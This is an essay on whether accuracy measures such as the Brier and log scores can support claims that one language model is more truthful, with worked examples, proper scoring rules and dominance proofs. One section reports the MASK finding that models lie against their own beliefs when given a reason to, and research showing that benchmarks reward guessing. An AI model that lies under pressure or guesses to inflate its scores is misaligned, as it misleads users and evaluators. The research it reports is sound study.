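# Whether any single accuracy measure can ground claims that one AI model is more truthful

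## What it means to call one model more truthful than another

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly computing a probability for each possible next piece of text. People ask these models factual questions, and researchers and companies rank the models by how well the answers match the facts. Every such ranking needs an accuracy measure, a formula that turns a model's answers and the facts into a number. There are many such formulas, some of which come from the grading of weather forecasts, and statisticians and philosophers have long argued over which is best. The question is whether any one of them can support the claim that one model is more truthful than another, or whether the claim holds only relative to the chosen formula.

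Two models each assign a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1 that a statement is true, to the same ten true statements. Model A gives every statement 0.6. Model B gives nine of them 0.95 and the tenth 0.001. Two common formulas measure how far these credences are from the truth, and lower scores are better on both. For true statements, the Brier score averages the squared difference between each credence and 1, and the log score averages the negative natural logarithm of each credence.

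- Brier score of A: (1 − 0.6)² = 0.160 on every statement, so 0.160 on average.
- Brier score of B: [9 × (1 − 0.95)² + (1 − 0.001)²] / 10 = (0.0225 + 0.9980) / 10 = 0.102.
- Log score of A: −ln 0.6 = 0.511 on every statement, so 0.511 on average.
- Log score of B: [9 × (−ln 0.95) + (−ln 0.001)] / 10 = (0.462 + 6.908) / 10 = 0.737.

B is more accurate by the Brier score and A by the log score, and the tenth statement accounts for the whole disagreement. A single Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, while a log penalty grows without limit as the credence in a truth nears zero. If B had given that statement a credence of 0.01 instead of 0.001, its log score would have been 0.507 and it would have led on both measures, though its Brier score would have changed only from 0.102 to 0.100. Which model is better for a user can also depend on how high a credence they require before acting. Someone who acts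 on any credence above 0.5 does better with A, while someone who acts only above 0.9 does better with B.

### Truthfulness, honesty, calibration and knowledge

In a call for research proposals, Owain Evans describes a system as truthful to the degree that it avoids false statements, and as honest if it asserts only what it believes. A model that believes the Earth is flat, and says so, is honest but not truthful. If it instead answers "round" to do better on a science quiz, it is truthful but not honest.

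In practice, a more accurate model can be less honest. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first gave each model a reason to misstate a fact. They then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as the model's belief. If the earlier statement contradicted that belief, they counted it as a lie. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the accuracy of the beliefs and −0.60 with honesty, so models with more accurate beliefs tended to be less honest. Ren and colleagues complain that developers often present tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for Dutch government work, GPT-5 had the highest factuality score, 0.76, but the lowest score on the honesty test, 0.14.

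A model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives to statements match how often those statements are true. If it gives 0.7 to a hundred statements and seventy of them are true, it is calibrated on those statements. But a calibrated model can still be uninformative. If half the statements in a set are true, a model that gives 0.5 to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't distinguish the true statements from the false ones.

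Truthfulness also differs from knowledge. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question makes no false statements but shows no knowledge. Evans accepts that a truthful system may give vague answers or refuse to answer, though it will be most useful if it is also knowledgeable and candid. Most accuracy measures, however, reward correct answers as well as the absence of false ones, so a high score partly reflects how much a model knows. Treating such a score as a measure of truthfulness assumes that ignorance makes a model less truthful.

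### Counts of answers and credences

One way to compare models is to count their right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, where the model declines to answer. SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, uses this method. According to *HalluLens* (2025), a grader marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted, and these marks give three figures: the share of all questions answered correctly, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of those two shares.

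Even these simple figures can rank two models differently. Suppose model C attempts all of 100 questions and gets 50 right, while model D attempts 50, gets 42 right and declines the rest. C leads on overall correctness, 50% to 42%, but D leads on attempted questions, 84% to 50%, and on the F-score, 56% to 50%. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the general point with two models that differ only in that one admits uncertainty and never invents an answer, while the other guesses whenever it is unsure. If a right answer earns a point and everything else earns nothing, the guesser scores higher. They found that most of the main benchmarks graded this way.

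Penalizing errors changes the incentive to answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k. If a model has credence p in its best answer, its expected score from answering is p − k(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds k/(1 + k). *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the same link between a fixed penalty and a fixed confidence threshold. The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. In the example, D overtakes C once k exceeds about 0.19. Choosing k means deciding how sure a model should be before it answers, which can't be determined from the tally of answers.

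Credences are the other kind of data, and they carry more information but are difficult to obtain. A bare answer looks the same whether the model's confidence in it was 0.51 or 0.99, so it is impossible to recover credences from a tally of answers. Given credences and a threshold, however, one can work out which answers a model would have given and which it would have withheld.

### How researchers read a credence from a model

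Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish three techniques for estimating a model's credence, or degree of confidence, in a claim. Their example is the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. A researcher can ask the model how confident it is and take a reply of "75%" as a credence of 0.75. A researcher can also ask a hundred times who directed the film, in which case getting "David Fincher" 95 times suggests a credence of about 0.95. Or the researcher can ask "True or false?" and read off the probability that the model computes for the token (a word or part of a word) "True".

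Each technique has its own source of distortion. A stated percentage is sampled text, so asking the same question again may produce a different number. The frequency of an answer depends on a setting called temperature, which the user controls. A model computes a raw value x for each possible token and converts it into a probability proportional to e^(x/T), where T is the temperature. If "Yes" has a raw value one unit above "No", and no other token matters, "Yes" has a probability of 0.73 at temperature 1, 0.88 at temperature 0.5 and 0.62 at temperature 2, though the model itself is unchanged. Keeling and Street suggest that temperature 1, the usual value in training, is a defensible standard, but they know of no mechanism that would guarantee that frequencies track credences even at that setting.

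Token probabilities avoid sampling noise, but they apply to words rather than to claims, as credences do. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm the same claim, so a researcher has to add up their probabilities. It is less clear what credence to assign to a model that puts 70% on "Yes" and 12% on "probably". Rewording the question without changing its meaning can also shift the probabilities.

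Experiments suggest that these effects are large. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answer, its stated confidence and the answer's grade fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability. The average token score rose from 0.15 after a bare question to 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. They then compared the calibration of stated confidence and the token score using expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and the share correct in each group. Changing the preceding text reversed which was better calibrated in 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set.

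Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four confidence signals across seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities had the smallest calibration error, followed by repeated sampling, verbal hedges such as "probably", and stated percentages. When they removed the answer options in a smaller check, hedges did better than token probabilities (0.490 against 0.537). Their explanation is that the probability of a freely worded answer reflects how fluent the text is as well as how likely it is to be true.

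A model may express different levels of confidence depending on how it is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models to express their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and by choosing whether to answer or pass when an error carried a penalty of 2. The rank correlations between pairs of formats were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07. Under that penalty, a model should answer whenever its credence exceeds two thirds, but the models passed in 27% of the cases where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

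The same study shows why a good calibration figure can mislead. On 842 questions, confidence derived from the verbal labels had about half the calibration error of confidence derived from agreement among sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070), but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). After recalibration, the label-based confidence stayed close to 28%, the overall rate of correct answers, so it did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

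All three experiments used open models, mostly small ones, because token probabilities are often unavailable for leading commercial systems. The effects may differ in size in those systems, but the choice of technique still affects what a comparison measures. A stated percentage is part of the model's answer, so scoring it bears directly on truthfulness. Token probabilities come from the model's internal computation, and a model could score well on them while its answer states something else.

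It is also unclear whether models have credences at all. Keeling and Street find it plausible that they do but call the evidence inconclusive. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, hold that an internal state is belief-like to the degree that it meets four standards (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use), but leave open whether any model has such a state. This doubt makes honesty hard to assess, but truthfulness is easier because we can observe what a model says. In comparisons of models, a credence is in practice whatever number a specified technique yields.

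### Scoring rules and propriety

An inaccuracy measure, or scoring rule, turns a credence x and a truth value into a penalty. The Brier penalty is (1 − x)² for a true statement and x² for a false one. The log penalty is −ln x for a true statement and −ln(1 − x) for a false one. The spherical penalty depends on the direction of the vector (x, 1 − x). It is 1 − x/√(x² + (1 − x)²) for a true statement and 1 − (1 − x)/√(x² + (1 − x)²) for a false one. Percent correct depends only on whether the credence fell on the right side of 0.5. Absolute error is the distance between the credence and the truth value.

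| Measure (lower is better) | Penalty on a true statement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − x)² | 0.160 | 0.102 |
| Log | −ln x | 0.511 | 0.737 |
| Spherical | 1 − x/√(x² + (1 − x)²) | 0.168 | 0.101 |
| Percent correct, as share wrong | 0 if x > 0.5, otherwise 1 | 0.000 | 0.100 |
| Absolute error | 1 − x | 0.400 | 0.145 |

Model A leads on both the log score and percent correct, but for unrelated reasons. B's one miss lowers its percent correct by the same amount however far off it was, while the log score depends heavily on the size of the miss. If B had given the tenth statement a probability of 0.4, A would still lead on percent correct, but B would lead easily on the log score, with 0.138 to A's 0.511 (lower is better).

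One standard test narrows the field. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster expects the best score only by reporting its actual credence. Suppose the credence is p and the report is x. The expected Brier penalty is then

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²
= x² − 2px + p
= (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the report, and the square is zero only at x = p, so any other report has a worse expected score. Absolute error fails the test because its expected value, p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x = p + (1 − 2p)x, decreases as x increases whenever p is above 0.5, which makes 1 the best report. A forecaster with credence 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 but only 0.40 for reporting 1.

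The log and spherical scores are also strictly proper. Percent correct is only weakly proper. With a credence of 0.6, every report above 0.5 has the same expected score, so percent correct neither penalizes nor rewards exaggeration.

Propriety matters for people because it rewards honest reporting. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a person reports a credence x in a statement and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it proves true and 1 − x² dollars if it proves false, so someone who wants money has a reason to report their real credence. A language model cannot receive the payment and may not care about it. Unless training supplies an equivalent incentive, a strictly proper score can grade the numbers a model produces but does not ensure that they are sincere. Requiring propriety also does not settle how to rank the two models in the example of the ten statements, because the Brier and log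 scores are both strictly proper and rank them differently.

### The three parts of an overall measure

An overall measure of accuracy needs a formula for scoring each statement, a decision about how much each statement counts, and a rule for handling abstentions. People can reasonably dispute all three.

The table gave every statement equal weight. If the tenth concerns a drug dose and the other nine are sports trivia, an evaluator might count the tenth twice. B's Brier score then rises to 0.184 while A's stays at 0.160, so A leads on the same formula that had put B ahead. The unit of counting also matters. A long answer with one false claim among twenty true ones counts as a single failure if the unit is the answer, but as one error in twenty-one if the unit is the claim. An evaluator can also judge a model by its worst result instead of its average, which puts A far ahead under the Brier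 score, 0.160 to 0.998.

Suppose B declines to answer on the tenth statement and keeps its other credences. If the abstention is dropped from the average, B has a Brier score of 0.0025 and a log score of 0.051. If it counts as a credence of 0.5, the scores are 0.027 and 0.115. B beats A on both formulas under either convention. If the abstention counts as a credence of 0 in a true statement, B's Brier score returns to 0.102 and its log score becomes infinite. Dropping abstentions is not neutral, because it would let a model earn a nearly perfect score by answering only the question it was surest of.

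## Proofs that incoherent credences are less accurate, and what they say about comparing models

Reasonable accuracy measures could not disagree about two models, as the Brier and log scores do about models A and B, if one model scored better on all of them however the facts turned out. Philosophers and statisticians have proved that something close to this holds when a set of credences has one particular defect, incoherence.

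Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Any statement that must be true gets 1, any that cannot be true gets 0, and if two statements cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate credences. Someone who gives 0.8 to a statement X and 0.4 to its negation is incoherent, because the two should add up to 1. For a broad class of accuracy measures, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate however the facts turn out. Philosophers call this accuracy dominance and use it to defend probabilism, the view that rational credences are coherent.

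### Why incoherent credences lose

Credences of 0.8 in X and 0.4 in not-X are incoherent because they sum to 1.2. Their total Brier penalty over the two statements is (1 − 0.8)² + 0.4² = 0.20 if X is true and 0.8² + (1 − 0.4)² = 1.00 if X is false. A coherent alternative gives q to X and 1 − q to not-X, so its penalty is 2(1 − q)² if X is true and 2q² if X is false. The first is below 0.20 when q exceeds 0.684, and the second is below 1.00 when q is less than 0.707, so any q between those limits has a lower penalty whether X is true or false. At q = 0.7, for example, the penalties are 0.18 and 0.98.

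A graph shows why this happens, with the credence in X on the horizontal axis and the credence in not-X on the vertical axis. The two possible states of the facts are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the Brier penalty is the squared distance from the credences to the true corner. The coherent credences lie on the straight line between the corners, and the point on that line nearest to (0.8, 0.4) is (0.7, 0.3). The segment joining these two points has a squared length of 0.02 and meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras, moving from (0.8, 0.4) to (0.7, 0.3) therefore lowers the Brier penalty by 0.02 whether X is true or false. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that moving to the nearest coherent point also lowers the penalty in every possible case for any finite list of statements, with one corner for each logically possible combination of truth values.

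De Finetti's proof depends on squared distance, and a critic can ask why anyone should measure inaccuracy that way. The philosopher James Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, tried to remove the dependence by laying down six conditions on any measure of inaccuracy instead of choosing a formula:

- The penalty is never negative, changes continuously with the credences, and grows without limit as they move ever further from the truth values.
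- It depends only on the credences and the truth values.
- Moving one credence closer to its truth value, with the others fixed, always lowers it.
- Credences at the same distances from their truth values receive the same penalty.
- If two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is less inaccurate than either.
- If two sets are equally inaccurate, moving a given fraction of the way from the first to the second has the same effect as moving that fraction from the second to the first.

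Joyce proved that under any measure with these features, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate in every possible case. The fifth condition drew the sharpest criticism. Joyce defended it by arguing that if a change in credences does not improve accuracy, a bigger change in the same direction should not either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011), Patrick Maher pointed out that this argument supports only the weaker condition that the halfway set is no more inaccurate than the other two, and that the theorem is false under that weaker condition.

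In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) considered strictly proper scores that change continuously with the credence and are summed over statements. They proved that, for any such score, every incoherent forecast has a coherent rival with a lower penalty in every possible case, and no coherent forecast has a rival that does at least as well in every case.

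They proved the first result by generalizing the drawing. Each strictly proper score has its own measure of separation, called a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score, it is squared distance. An inequality version of Pythagoras's theorem holds for all these divergences, so moving incoherent credences to the nearest coherent point lowers the penalty at every corner. The nearest point can depend on the score. In the example, it is q = 0.710 under the log score, and moving there lowers the penalty by 0.049 whether X is true or false.

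The second result follows from strict propriety, which guarantees that if a coherent forecaster averages the possible penalties using their own probabilities, their forecast's average is lower than any other forecast's. A rival forecast that did at least as well in every possible case would have an average no higher than theirs, so no such rival can exist.

Later work relaxed the theorem's technical assumptions. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, notes that others had extended the theorem to continuous scores that are not sums over statements, and finds the weakest condition that can replace continuity. The argument still holds if statements have unequal weights, as long as those weights are fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof by Ben Levinstein that it fails if a statement's weight depends on the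 facts. For example, credences about a brother's welfare may matter much more to someone who has a brother than to someone who doesn't.

### Whether the premises assume the conclusion

The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper weights the two outcomes by p and 1 − p, so it assumes that the credence in the negation is 1 − p. Someone with credence 0.8 in a claim and 0.4 in its negation might weight the outcomes by those numbers instead. They would then minimize 0.8(1 − x)² + 0.4x², which is lowest at x = 0.667, so by their own weighting they would do better to report 0.667 than 0.8. Strict propriety rules this out only for coherent forecasters.

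John Norton, a philosopher of science, examines the dominance argument in *Scoring rules* and objects that the requirement gives probabilism an unfair advantage. In *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, Pruss develops the objection by imagining an opponent with a workable way of making decisions using incoherent credences. To value a bet, the opponent ranks its possible payoffs and starts with the lowest. For each step up to the next payoff, they add the increase multiplied by their credence that the bet will pay more than the lower amount. If their credence is 0.8 that X is true and 0.4 that X is false, a prize of $10 if X is true is worth $8 to them, and a prize of $10 if X is false is worth $4. Together the two prizes pay $10 whether or not X is true, and the method values the pair at $10, not at the $12 obtained by adding their separate values. The opponent therefore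 never prefers a package that is certain to pay less than another.

An opponent of probabilism may find propriety attractive and want a measure on which their own incoherent credences also look best to them. No measure can do this while also making every incoherent set of credences dominated, because the opponent would then prefer a coherent alternative that was sure to be less inaccurate. Pruss concludes that accuracy arguments give some evidence for probabilism, but not very much.

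The main defence of propriety is in Joyce's *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009). If a person expects other credences to be more accurate than their own, their own credences give them a reason not to rely on them. Joyce compares this position to believing "X, but I don't believe X". Any coherent credences could be the right ones to hold, because someone might learn that they match the objective chances and know nothing else relevant. A measure is therefore at fault if someone with coherent credences would, by that measure, expect other credences to be more accurate. This is a good case for protecting coherent credences, but, as Pruss complains, it does not explain why incoherent ones should go without the same protection.

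Joyce also proved a theorem that does not assume propriety. It covers sets of statements of which exactly one is true, such as X and not-X. It assumes that the penalty is finite and continuous, that moving credences closer to the truth always lowers the penalty, and that no coherent set of credences has a rival that does at least as well in every possible case. Joyce's first wording of the last assumption allowed exact ties, but a later correction excludes them because the proof depends on the stronger version. Under these assumptions, every incoherent set of credences is dominated by a coherent one. The theorem does not cover the log score because its penalties can be infinite.

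The new premise is weaker than propriety, but it still favours coherent credences from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection that Joyce's argument for the premise proves too much. If an agent could become certain that some incoherent credences were the only rational response to the agent's evidence, parallel reasoning would protect those credences too. But the theorem does not allow both coherent and incoherent credences to be protected.

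The case for rejecting some particular measures is stronger. Joyce considers a fair die and the six statements that it will land on one, on two and so on. Whatever the result, someone who gives each statement 1/6 has an average absolute error of 10/36, or 0.278, while someone who gives each statement 0 has an average of 1/6, or 0.167. Absolute error therefore always gives a better score to the person who is certain that the die will not land on any face. Even someone who does not accept probabilism can see that this is a poor measure of closeness to the truth. The example counts against absolute error, but it does not show that every acceptable measure must be strictly proper.

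The dispute over propriety need not affect comparisons between coherent models. Pruss proves that any bounded score that is proper for coherent credences can be extended to incoherent ones in a way that satisfies the imagined opponent. The opponent can therefore give coherent models their Brier scores and disagree only about how to score incoherent ones.

### Bronfman's objection

The theorems guarantee that, for each acceptable measure, some alternative improves on incoherent credences, but not that the same alternative does so for every measure. For credences of 0.8 in X and 0.4 in not-X, the log penalty is −ln 0.8 − ln(1 − 0.4) = 0.734 if X is true and −ln(1 − 0.8) − ln 0.4 = 2.526 if X is false. A coherent alternative with credence q in X has a penalty of −2 ln q if X is true and −2 ln(1 − q) if X is false, so it dominates when q is between about 0.693 and 0.717. The range for the Brier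 score was 0.684 to 0.707.

| Credences in X and not-X | Brier, X true | Brier, X false | Log, X true | Log, X false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.734 | 2.526 |
| 0.69 and 0.31 | 0.192 | 0.952 | 0.742 | 2.342 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.180 | 0.980 | 0.713 | 2.408 |
| 0.71 and 0.29 | 0.168 | 1.008 | 0.685 | 2.476 |

Moving to 0.69 is guaranteed to improve the Brier score but not the log score, which gets slightly worse if X is true. Moving to 0.71 is guaranteed to improve only the log score. Moving to 0.70 is guaranteed to improve both, so in this case someone unsure which measure is right still has a safe choice.

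In other cases, no alternative dominates on every measure. In *Replies to commentators on Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Phil, who has a credence of 0.9 in X and 0.2 in not-X. The coherent credences in X that dominate Phil's run from about 0.8387 to 0.8480 on the spherical score and from about 0.8485 to 0.8586 on the log score. These ranges do not overlap, and Pettigrew notes that no alternative, coherent or incoherent, dominates on both measures.

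Aaron Bronfman first raised this difficulty in an unpublished paper. If any change to Phil's credences risks making them less accurate on some legitimate measure, it is not obvious that Phil is irrational to keep them. Joyce illustrates this with two theories of human well-being. Both imply that a person in Boston would be better off somewhere in Australia, but that place is Sydney on the first theory and Coober Pedy on the second, and each theory ranks the other's place below Boston. It does not follow that the person would be better off in Australia.

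Joyce nevertheless thinks the argument for probabilism survives. People with incoherent credences can know, from the properties of reasonable measures alone, that a more accurate alternative exists, and people with coherent credences are never in that position. Joyce adds that the objection no longer applies if one measure is correct in each context, even if nobody knows which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related reply, that a norm can rule out a set of credences without specifying a particular replacement.

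Pettigrew accepts that a norm need not give advice but thinks the objection still stands, and tests it against three views of what it means for several measures to be legitimate. On the first, one measure is correct but unknown. Phil is then uncertain about both the measure and X, and no alternative does better under every combination of measure and truth value for X. On the second, inaccuracy is a vague notion, so one set of credences is definitely less inaccurate than another only if it is less inaccurate on every legitimate measure. Phil's credences are then not definitely dominated. On the third, each person chooses a measure. The argument then works only if everyone must choose exactly one, a requirement Pettigrew finds too strong. Pettigrew answers the objection by requiring the distance between two sets of credences to be the same in both directions, which leaves the Brier score as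 the only legitimate measure.

Joyce's reply may be enough for a philosopher who wants to show that incoherence is a defect. It is less helpful for comparing two particular models, because knowing that a better alternative exists does not show which of the two is better. Suppose one model gives 0.8 to X and 0.4 to not-X, and another gives 0.69 and 0.31. The second has the better Brier score whether or not X is true, but if X is true the first has the better log score. Pettigrew's solution would settle the comparison, provided the case for the Brier score holds up.

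### Why dominance rarely ranks two models

Even with a single agreed measure, dominance is of little use for ranking models on a leaderboard. By the second result of Predd and colleagues, if two models have different coherent credences in the same statements, neither dominates the other under a strictly proper score. Whichever model scores better on the actual facts would score worse under some other possible set of facts. For example, model B has a better Brier score than model A when all ten statements are true, but if all ten had been false, A would have scored better, with 0.360 to B's 0.812.

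A model also cannot be incoherent on most factual benchmarks. If the questions are logically unrelated, every combination of truth values is possible, so any list of numbers between 0 and 1 is coherent. A model could give 0.99 to every falsehood on such a test without breaking any law of probability. Incoherence can appear only when an evaluator asks about related statements, such as a claim and its negation or a claim and one of its consequences.

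When statements are related, dominance can sometimes rank two forecasts. Predd and colleagues give an example with two events, the first of which cannot happen without the second. One forecaster gives them coherent probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, and a rival gives incoherent probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55. The coherent forecaster has the lower total Brier penalty in every possible case, with 0.17 against 0.205 if both events happen, 0.37 against 1.105 if only the second does, and 1.17 against 1.205 if neither does.

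A coherent forecaster does not always beat an incoherent one. Someone who gives 0.5 to X and 0.5 to not-X is coherent and has a Brier penalty of 0.50 whether or not X is true. The incoherent pair 0.8 and 0.4 has a penalty of only 0.20 if X is true. The theorem guarantees that some coherent forecast dominates the incoherent one, but there is no reason to expect a rival model to make that forecast.

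A dominating alternative is also not always the best repair, since a repair that doesn't guarantee improvement can have higher expected accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson about credences that match known chances. Suppose the chance of X is known to be 0.8, and someone has credences of 0.8 in X and 0.4 in not-X. Every pair that dominates these on the Brier score changes the first credence, which was right. The natural repair is to keep 0.8 and lower the other credence to 0.2. This pair doesn't dominate the original, because its penalty is higher if X is false (1.28 against 1.00). But given the chance of 0.8, its expected penalty is 0.32, compared with 0.36 for the original and 0.34 for the dominating pair 0.7 and 0.3.

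The weak correlations that Ghosh and colleagues found between different ways of expressing confidence give some reason to expect incoherence in language models. But they compared several measurements of the same credence, not credences in logically related statements, so their results do not show how often a model's probabilities for X and not-X fail to add up to 1. Rescaling the token probabilities of "True" and "False" to sum to 1 can also hide incoherence, because the resulting pair is coherent whatever probability the model would assign to the negation if asked about it separately.

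### When one model is closer to the truth on every statement

Dominance compares credences across every way the facts might have been, but someone grading a benchmark usually has the answers. Given those answers, the grader needs a ranking that stays the same across measures. In one simple case, where one model's credences are closer to the truth than another's on every statement, that model scores better on every measure that Joyce calls truth-directed. A measure is truth-directed if the penalty always falls when some credences move closer to the actual truth values and none move further away.

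Suppose that model E gives 0.7 to each of the ten true statements to which model A gave 0.6. E's penalty is lower than A's on the Brier score (0.090 against 0.160), the log score (0.357 against 0.511) and the spherical score (0.081 against 0.168). It is also lower on absolute error (0.3 against 0.4), which is truth-directed but not proper. Reweighting the statements or judging each model by its worst result doesn't change the order. The models tie on percent correct, because both give every statement more than 0.5.

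Calibration can rank two people in the opposite order from accuracy. Joyce gave an example in 1998 with four statements, two true and two false, and a calibration index that averages the squared gap between each credence and the share of truths among the statements that received it. Someone who gives 0.5 to all four has a perfect index of 0. Someone who gives 1 to both truths, and 0.1 and 0 to the falsehoods, is closer to the truth on every statement but has a worse index, 0.0025. In a further case, a person gives 0.9 to two of the statements, on strong evidence, and 0.5 to the other two, then learns that exactly two of the four are true. The person should lower the credences in the last two. Lowering the first two to 0.5 instead would guarantee perfect calibration but ignore the evidence.

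The guarantee requires being closer on every statement, so a single exception, such as B's tenth statement, removes it, and exceptions become almost certain as a test grows. If a better model had a 90% chance of being closer on each question, independently of the others, it would be closer on all of them about 35% of the time with ten questions, but only about once in 38,000 times with a hundred. On a benchmark of ordinary size, agreement between measures has to come from a weaker condition, such as forecast dominance, in which one forecaster does at least as well as another in expectation under every proper score.

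## Axioms and test cases for the Brier and log scores

When neither of two models is closer to the truth on every statement, their ranking can depend on the measure. Philosophers and statisticians have tried to determine the right measure by argument alone. One method is to state axioms, conditions that any measure of inaccuracy should meet, and prove that only one measure meets them all. Another is to find two sets of credences, one plainly more accurate than the other, and reject any measure that ranks them in the wrong order.

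Many of these arguments concern questions with several options, exactly one of which is right. The Brier penalty on such a question is the sum of the squared differences over all the options. The log penalty is usually −ln of the credence in the right option.

### Axioms for the Brier score

Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2009), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism I*, start from the principle that a norm should not demand the impossible. They argue that under most measures, the aim of minimizing inaccuracy can require a person to change their credences in two incompatible ways. Only quadratic measures, which are versions of the Brier score, always avoid this conflict.

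This result depends mostly on one axiom, which requires inaccuracy to increase with the Euclidean distance between the credences and the truth values (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* objects that Leitgeb and Pettigrew give no reason to prefer this distance to others, such as Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences). Suppose one person's credences miss the truth by 0.3 on each of two statements, while another's miss by 0 and 0.5. The first person is closer to the truth by Euclidean distance (0.42 against 0.50) but further from it by Manhattan distance (0.6 against 0.5). If Manhattan distance replaces Euclidean distance and the other axioms stay the same, the only measure left is absolute error. There are good reasons to reject absolute error,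 such as the example of the die, but the axiom excludes it by assumption.

D'Agostino and Sinigaglia (2010) derive the Brier score from two conditions. The first is that inaccuracy is a sum over statements, with each term increasing with the difference between the credence and the truth value. The second applies the same formula to the distance between two people's credences. Suppose Ann and Bob rank two statements in the same order, and we swap Bob's two credences. The distance between Ann's and Bob's credences should then increase by an amount that depends only on the gap between Ann's two credences and the gap between Bob's.

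If Ann and Bob both assign credences of 0.5 and 0.6 to the two statements, swapping Bob's credences raises the sum of squared differences from 0 to 0.02. If Bob's credences are 0.2 and 0.3 instead, the swap raises the sum from 0.18 to 0.20, also by 0.02. With absolute differences, the swap adds 0.2 in the first case and nothing in the second. The condition on swaps therefore selects squared differences, but only from among measures based on differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why inaccuracy should not depend on ratios, and notes that replacing differences with ratios throughout would allow a logarithmic measure.

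The economist Reinhard Selten (1998) proved that only the Brier score satisfies a certain set of four axioms. McCutcheon points out in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* that the log score meets three of them, so the choice between the two scores depends on the fourth, Neutrality. A forecaster who reports one probability when another is correct can expect an extra penalty, and Neutrality requires this penalty to stay the same if the two probabilities are swapped. On a single statement, the extra Brier penalty is the squared difference between the probabilities, so it is 0.0625 whether the forecaster reports 0.5 when the true probability is 0.25 or reports 0.25 when it is 0.5. The extra log penalties are 0.131 and 0.144, respectively. Selten defends the axiom as fair because, if one of two theories is right and nobody knows which, the measure should not treat one as a worse mistake than the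 other.

McCutcheon replies with an example of two forecasters. One gives 1/2 to an event with a true probability of 1/4, and the other gives 1/4 to an independent event with a true probability of 1/2, so their expected Brier losses are equal. Suppose each also gives the correct probability to the other's event, and both know the events are independent. Neither has made a new mistake, but if an evaluator scores them on the four possible combinations of the two events, their expected Brier penalties are 0.750 and 0.766. Their log losses stay at 0.131 and 0.144, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The example shows that equal Brier losses on separate questions may become unequal when an evaluator combines the questions. It does not refute Neutrality, which compares two probabilities for the same event.

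Pettigrew's case for the Brier score also depends on symmetry, the claim that distance should be the same in both directions. People have a strong intuition that inaccuracy is the distance between a person's credences and the ideal ones, but no intuition about the direction in which to measure it. Pettigrew infers that the direction makes no difference. Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, answers that a lack of intuitions is not evidence of symmetry. Dunn adds that the two directions correspond to different questions: how far a credence of 0.7 is from a full truth, and how far complete certainty is from a statement that is only 0.7 true. There is no obvious reason why the answers should be the same.

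### Locality and the log score

The main argument for the log score is that a penalty should depend only on the credence given to the option that turned out to be right, a condition called locality. In 1966 Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved that, with three or more options, the log score is the only strictly proper score that satisfies locality, apart from changes of scale. They assumed that the penalty varies smoothly with the credence, but McCutcheon proves that this assumption is unnecessary.

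With the assumption, the proof is short. Let f(x) be the penalty for giving credence x to the right option. A forecaster with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ who reports x₁, x₂ and x₃ expects a penalty of

p₁f(x₁) + p₂f(x₂) + p₃f(x₃).

The reports must add up to 1. At the best report, moving a tiny amount of credence from one option to another does not change the expected penalty, so p₁f′(x₁) = p₂f′(x₂) = p₃f′(x₃). Propriety requires the best report to be the forecaster's actual probabilities, so p × f′(p) must have the same value for every p. Only multiples of −ln p have this property and give a penalty of zero for certainty in the truth.

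With only two options, the credence in one determines the credence in the other, so every measure is local. Locality therefore gives no reason to prefer the log score on a test of separate true-or-false statements.

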